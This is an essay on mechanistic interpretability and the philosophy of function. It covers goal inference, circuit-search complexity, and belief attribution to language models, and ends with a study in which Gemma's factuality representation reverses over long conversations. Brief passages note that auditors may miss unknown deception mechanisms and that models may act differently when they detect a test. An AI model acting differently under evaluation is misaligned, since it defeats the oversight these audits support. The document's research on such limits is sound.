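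Even two networks that both add angles can have very different weights. If each hour moves 150° around the circle instead of 30°, then 9 is at 1,350° and 5 is at 750°. Their sum is 2,100°, which is equivalent to 300°, the new position of 2. With 113 numbers, there are 56 such arrangements, and a network that uses five of them could use any of about 3.8 million combinations. A probe trained on one combination might not work on another, but a Fourier transform, which detects repeating patterns whatever their spacing, can find the circles in both.

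Rajcic and Søgaard's argument has better support here than in their own experiment. Someone who knows only how to look for added angles could examine a network that uses midpoints and wrongly conclude that it can't add. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) similarly explains that methods that start from a specified algorithm can't discover a circuit for an algorithm nobody has thought of. An auditor who fails to find a known mechanism for deception therefore can't conclude that the model has no mechanism for it.

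But it isn't clear how different the two methods are. In 2025, McCracken and colleagues argued that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm, and that trained networks generally use it for this task. Both methods put numbers on circles and combine their positions, so the networks arguably share an algorithm but carry it out differently. Whether they count as the same depends on how much detail the description includes. Which method a network uses matters for predicting its errors, but the more abstract description may be enough to recognise that it adds modulo 113.

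### One behaviour, several goals

The opposite problem is that the same behaviour can fit several goals. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that nobody can infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour without assuming something about how rational it is. A mouse that always goes to the cheese may value cheese at 1 and choose the best option, value it at −1 and choose the worst, or value nothing and follow a fixed rule. They showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because such odd explanations can be about as simple as the sensible one.

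More varied tests can help rule out the fixed rule. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a standard test for habits, in which experimenters move the water in a maze that a rat has learned. If the rat stops going to the old place, this is evidence that it was after the water. On their account, a goal, unlike a habit, combines with new knowledge to produce suitable behaviour.

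The other two explanations may describe the same network. Suppose one layer computes a value for each option and the next layer uses these values to choose a move. Reversing the signs of both the values and the weights that multiply them leaves every choice unchanged, just as (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both compute 6*x*. A researcher who finds a lower value for cheese therefore can't conclude that the mouse dislikes cheese without checking how the next layer uses that value.

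Abel and Ho make a related point about rewards, the numbers that represent goals in reinforcement learning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because rewards matter only through the preferences they give the agent. For example, values of 0, 1 and 2 for three outcomes give the same preferences as 10, 15 and 20, even when the agent has to choose between gambles. Two networks could therefore contain different numbers and have the same goal.

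Some goals don't correspond to any reward function of the usual kind. Suppose an agent passes two forks, and all that matters is that it turns the same way at both. If each reward depends only on the current fork and turn, then:

value(left, left) + value(right, right) = value(left, right) + value(right, left)

The two acceptable routes together collect the rewards for a left turn and a right turn at each fork, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable routes can't both be worth more than the unacceptable ones. Abel and Ho cite a 2021 proof that every finite environment of a standard kind has some set of acceptable policies that such rewards can't express. An auditor who looks only for a reward attached to each situation would miss a goal like this, although the agent could easily pursue it by remembering its first turn.

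An agent may not need to represent its goal at all. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a 2024 experiment by El-Gaby and colleagues, in which cells in the brains of mice tracked how far the mice had progressed through a task rather than which goal they were heading for. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that AI researchers may be looking in vain for representations of specific goals, and recommend studying agents in realistic simulations instead. Their warning is reasonable, but researchers could still look for the weights that produce a mechanism for tracking progress.

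### How hard is the search?

Even when a network contains a suitable circuit, finding it may take too long. If a researcher wants to know which ten of a network's 100 hidden neurons are enough to produce its answer to one input, there are about 17 trillion possible sets to try.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied many questions of this kind for multilayer perceptrons. Assuming certain widely accepted conjectures, they proved that many are intractable, meaning no method can answer them in reasonable time for all large networks. Many remain intractable even if approximate answers are accepted or the search is limited to small circuits.

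The best known of these conjectures is P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but no known method finds one significantly faster than trying every group.

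Another conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1], is about searches for a small set within a larger one. Trying every set of 10 neurons in a network of 1,000 takes about 10²³ tests. A method that found a set of *k* neurons among *n* in 2ᵏ*n*² steps would need only about a billion steps. The conjecture implies that for some problems, including finding *k* mutual friends among *n* people, no method has a running time of this general form, where *k* changes the multiplier but not the power of *n*.

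In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. ETH stated that, for some fixed *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*.

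Adolfi and colleagues' hardness results assume P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1]. ETH would imply both assumptions, but both could hold without it, so the refutation of ETH does not undermine their results. It does remove support for more exact estimates of how quickly the running time of such searches must grow with *k*.

The new algorithm also makes no difference in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is just an exhaustive search for any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

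A worst-case result applies to the hardest networks of a given size, and trained networks may be much easier to analyze. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that some less demanding problems are tractable, such as finding a working circuit that contains at least one necessary part. Suppose a researcher removes a network's 1,000 neurons in a fixed order. The full network gives the right answer and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks it. The researcher can find such a neuron in about ten tests by testing the halfway point and repeatedly halving the range. The resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of neurons it doesn't need.

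*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a practical method that needs computation roughly proportional to the square of the number of places it examines in the model, which is manageable even for large models. Methods like this can help a researcher find one mechanism behind a behaviour and then test it. They are less help to an auditor who wants to show that a goal is absent, because the auditor has to rule out every circuit that could serve it, including ones that work in ways nobody has described.

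## Does a part have a function apart from its context?

A network's weights and architecture (the plan of how its parts connect) determine its output for every possible input, except for the effect of any random numbers that the software uses to choose among likely tokens. This is the best argument for context-free reading. In principle, a researcher with the weights and architecture can work out what the model would do with a text that nobody has written yet, whereas tests cover only the texts that someone has tried.

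Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, make a related argument for studying how a network's parts work together. Because nobody can test every input, they want explanations that let researchers anticipate behaviour in new situations. Their example is the image model CLIP, which mistook an apple for a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this, but researchers could easily explain it once they found neurons in CLIP that respond to written words as well as to images. This is a good reason to look inside a network, but not to look only at its weights. Kästner and Crook also recommend experiments on the running system.

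### What the weights leave open

Even a complete account of a network's computation leaves out some facts that bear on what a part is for, such as which inputs the network receives and how it was trained. A circuit that recognises Icelandic may often be active in a chatbot for the city of Reykjavik and never in one for a Brazilian bank. Two different training tasks can also produce exactly the same network, so the computation alone doesn't determine which task it was trained on.

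It also leaves out what the outputs do in the world. The classic illustration comes from neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's 1984 book *Vehicles*, a series of thought experiments about simple carts. Suppose a cart has a light sensor on each side, a motor for each wheel, and a controller that passes on each sensor's reading unchanged. A lamp to the left of the cart gives readings of 3 on the left and 1 on the right. If each output drives the motor on its own side, the left wheel turns faster and the cart swings right, away from the lamp. If the wires to the motors cross, the right wheel turns faster and the cart heads for the lamp. Onlookers might say that the first cart fears light and the second attacks it, but the controller's weights are the same in both.

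A defender of context-free reading can reply that we should read the whole cart, including its wires. This works for a part inside a network, because its connections to other parts are also weights. But the network's connections to the outside world are not weights. When a language model outputs a command to delete a file, software outside the model determines whether the command reaches a company's server or a copy made for testing. We can learn from the weights what a controller would do under each wiring, but not which wiring it has.

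### Two accounts of function

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function. Philosophers have two main accounts of the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), many philosophers also want an account to exclude accidental uses, such as a nose holding up glasses, and to allow for malfunction.

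*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) defines a part's function by what it contributes to a capacity of the larger system. Pumping is a function of the heart because it helps explain how the body delivers oxygen. The rival account defines function by the part's history. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. In 1984, Ruth Millikan developed a version based on selection. Hearts are there because the hearts of earlier animals pumped blood, which helped those animals survive and reproduce. The thumping sound did not help, so it is a side effect.

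Cummins denies that what a natural part does can explain why it is there. In one of his examples, a stone falls from a ruined building onto a mosaic of the zodiac, and for centuries local people use its shadow to tell the time. Telling the time is now the stone's function, but that isn't why it landed there. Cummins argues that a thing's function explains its presence only when someone put it there deliberately. Defenders of the selected-effects view can reply that hearts, unlike the stone, had ancestors whose pumping helped to produce them.

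This reply works even better for weights than for hearts. Each training step uses the gradient to estimate how a small change in a weight would affect the loss, then moves the weight accordingly. A weight's past effects therefore help to cause its present value. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a set of weights has the function it was selected for, which depends on its role in reducing the training loss. They acknowledge that mutations are random while training moves weights towards lower loss, but they think the difference doesn't matter because evolution and training both provide a standard for normal and abnormal operation.

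The two accounts often agree about a trained network, but not always:

| Case | Causal contribution | Selected effect |
|---|---|---|
| An interference weight that arose only as a by-product | No function in predicting text, but possibly one in producing mistakes | No function |
| An attention head that detects nested lists but fails on long ones | Lacks this function on long lists | Has this function but fails to perform it |
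| A neuron that happens to be useful for detecting spam, which nobody trained the model to do | Has this function in a spam filter | Lacks this function |

Both accounts have drawbacks. On Cummins's account, the researcher chooses which capacity to explain, so the same weight can have one function in writing polite letters and another in writing phishing emails. On the selected-effects account, training may have made millions of small changes to a weight for different reasons. Suppose a weight starts at 0.1, and training on French adds 0.5, training on code adds 0.4 and training on poems subtracts 0.3. No single effect explains the final value of 0.7. But unlike biologists studying evolution, developers can record a training run or repeat it with different data. They can therefore investigate what a weight was selected for, though not from its final value alone.

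Millikan (2021) considers it pointless to argue about which analysis of function is correct, and asks instead which notions are useful and how they relate. Both notions are useful for AI safety. An auditor can better predict what a model will do by knowing what each part contributes. If the model does something harmful, the developer also needs to know whether training rewarded the harmful effect or produced it as a by-product, because a better reward might fix the problem only in the first case.

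### Does a brain area change its function?

Philosophers of neuroscience have a similar dispute about parts of the brain. Contextualists, such as Daniel Burnston, hold that a part's function can change with events outside it. Invariantists hold that a part has the same functions in every context. Barack (2024) takes a position between them in *Context and Neural Function*.

One of Barack's examples is area MT, a visual region of the primate brain. Neurons in MT signal the direction and speed of motion. The same neurons also signal depth in the same way, by firing most for a preferred value and less for values further away. Researchers therefore can't divide MT into a motion part and a depth part, and no single description at a useful level of detail seems to cover both jobs. Contextualists conclude that MT's function is to signal motion in some contexts and depth in others.

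Barack separates the competence to perform a function from its performance, a distinction that Noam Chomsky drew for language. A speaker who stumbles over a sentence still knows the language. Similarly, MT is still competent to signal motion when a monkey looks at a motionless scene. On this view, MT always has both competences, and context affects only which one it performs.

Burnston objects that the aim is to explain what MT contributes to perception, and that this contribution varies with context. Barack replies that explanations in neuroscience are generalisations, so they must allow for occasions when a part doesn't perform its function. We still can't assign a part just any function. MT, for example, never signals touch, so it isn't competent to do so.

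It is harder to see how a part could have two opposite functions at once. In 2008, Reynolds and Berridge injected rats with a substance that disrupts signals in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation. At many sites in the middle of this region, the injection could cause eating and drinking in a quiet, home-like environment but fearful behaviour in a noisy one. If such a site has the same competences in every environment, it seems to have the functions of producing both desire and dread.

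Barack avoids the contradiction by making the context part of the function. The site is competent to produce desire at home and dread in the noisy environment, and it has both competences wherever the rat is. Similarly, a car's piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air while the car accelerates, but it is still competent to compress plain air when the driver uses the engine as a brake.

Some changes to the surrounding network do alter a part's competence. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, helps to direct both eye movements and attention. If it lost its connection to the nerves that move the eyes, it would no longer be competent to direct eye movements, even with its own neurons unchanged. Barack therefore attributes competences to a part only within a particular network.

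### A weight with several jobs

Suppose a weight of 2 connects an early neuron to a later one, and the early neuron is active for numbers in both dates and prices. The rest of the network uses the doubled signal to predict a month in a date and a currency in a price. The weight multiplies by 2 in both cases, but a contextualist would say that its function changes. On Barack's view, the weight always has both competences, and the text determines which one it performs.

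Barack's view suits trained networks because their weights normally stay fixed during use. If a researcher lists what a weight does under each condition, the list stays true for new text. But a competence has to be more than a bare capacity, since a weight of 2 could double any signal, including one that no input ever produces. Barack needs a standard for which capacities count, and suggests that evolution, development, learning or control can provide it. For a weight, the obvious source is training, but the weights don't record their training history. Competences in this sense must therefore depend partly on context too.

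A part's function also depends on the surrounding network. Some nodes in sparse models have different roles after pruning, perhaps because removing the rest of the network changed what they could do. Fine-tuning can also change a part's role without changing the part itself. If fine-tuning reverses the sign of a later weight, a neuron that used to make "euros" more likely may make it less likely, just as crossing the wires reverses the way Braitenberg's cart turns. In a transformer, the routes between parts also change from one sentence to the next, because each input determines which tokens the attention heads copy from.

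### Do beliefs and goals require behaviour?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that attributing beliefs, desires or intentions to a language model requires studying its behaviour in many settings. They criticise a common procedure in which researchers list the features of a belief, look inside the model for a state that has them, and conclude that this state is a belief. (Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use make up one such list.)

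Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent during a trial, and plan everything around it, without believing it. Both states guide action, can concern any subject and have to be fairly consistent with other states. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. To tell which state someone is in, we have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what changes. Friedman and Duede think current probes are much too coarse to distinguish the two states.

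Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. When the language model Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, it represented a word for the end of the line in advance, but another suitable word also influenced what it wrote. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this as evidence that the model lacked the firm commitment of a human intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a backup plan in mind, and often choose a first plan that leaves the backup open. The internal evidence is therefore consistent with the model either having or lacking a humanlike intention.

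They propose starting with behaviour and varying the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can access. They support this with a case from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields and sense disturbances in them. Researchers had mapped how these fish respond to signals that cover the whole body, but realised only after watching the fish hunt that prey cause much narrower signals. Testing those narrower signals revealed a filtering mechanism that the researchers would otherwise have missed.

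Goldstein and Levinstein expect more from internal evidence. They compare two views of the mind. Interpretationists, such as Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its complex behaviour, whatever is inside it. Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor, hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein think it will be easier to settle whether language models have beliefs on the representationalist view, because behavioural evidence about these models is limited but researchers have "perfect internal access" to them.

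Their leading example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a board. Probes on its activations classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Friedman and Duede point out that such results depend on the concepts researchers look for. Probes that classified each piece as the current player's or the opponent's gave very different results from probes that classified it as black or white.

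Goldstein and Levinstein don't suggest that access to every number in a model is enough, and they doubt that a representation can be a belief unless it guides behaviour stably across prompts. So they agree with Friedman and Duede that the role of an internal state matters, and disagree mainly about how much we can learn about that role by looking inside the model.

Language models often behave very differently when the prompt changes slightly. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this the most serious threat to the idea that the models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. In that case, we should look for a model's goals mainly in its activations. Alternatively, one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different behaviour,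 and we should then look mainly in the weights. Goldstein and Levinstein divide beliefs similarly, into representations stored in the weights and those currently in use in the activations.

A system's desires might even be outside the network. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that many accounts of belief and desire apply to language agents, which use a language model but represent beliefs and desires in ordinary sentences. One of an agent's desires could be a line of text that the model reads and acts on.

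Representationalists can answer Friedman and Duede that probes aren't limited to a single setting. A researcher could vary the evidence and the stakes, record a model's activations, and look in them for the difference between belief and acceptance. Friedman and Duede could reply that this method relies on the varied settings they recommend. They also accept that internal methods have some value, and that behavioural tests have to allow for models that act differently when they detect a test. Their argument is convincing against conclusions from a few narrow tests, but it doesn't show that internal methods must fail. Williams and colleagues consider the contrast between internal and behavioural methods misleading, because researchers already use behaviour to measure the effect of changing a part, and a model's unusual mistakes can suggest which mechanism to look for.

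### Representations that reverse during a conversation

Friedman and Duede cite a 2025 experiment that measured only behaviour. Researchers asked language models for their views on issues such as banning single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside a model when its answers change in this way.

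They trained a linear probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B to predict whether a "yes" or "no" answer was factual, using the model's activations as it processed the answer. Such a probe might detect only which answer the model is supposed to give, so they also trained it on prompts announcing "opposite day", when the model was supposed to give wrong answers. They then replayed ready-made conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In another, it praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god.

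For each question, the researchers subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the factual one. If the factual answer scores 2 and the false one −1, the difference is 3. If the scores swap, it is −3. On general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, the total difference stayed positive throughout both conversations. On questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative, so the direction that had marked factual answers now marked false ones. The model's own answers changed too, as these accuracy figures show:

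| Questions | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

It is debatable which answers about a model's consciousness are factual, but the same reversal occurred on the chakra questions. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma behaved similarly, while the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed.

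Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. When they had it play both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the representation shifted back and forth with the side it was playing. Science fiction stories had much less effect than conversations. When the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers about chakras, the representation moved partway back.

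A contextualist could say that the direction's function changed during the conversation. An invariantist could say that it always marked what the current character treats as true, and that "factual" was the wrong label. This second view would explain why general facts were stable, since even a character who believes in chakras can know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. To decide between the two views, researchers would have to find the weights that read this direction and check whether they use it the same way before and after the reversal. Lampinen and colleagues haven't identified the mechanism. They also measured the activations after the answer appeared, so their probe results don't show that the model uses this direction to choose its answer.

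In a separate test, the researchers changed the model's activations before it answered. Adding a particular direction to the activations made "yes" more likely when there was no earlier conversation. For the chakra questions, adding the same direction after the chakra conversation made "yes" less likely, although for the consciousness questions its effect was much the same before and after the conversation. A developer who checks a safety intervention only on short prompts could therefore push the model the wrong way in a long conversation, even though no weight has changed.
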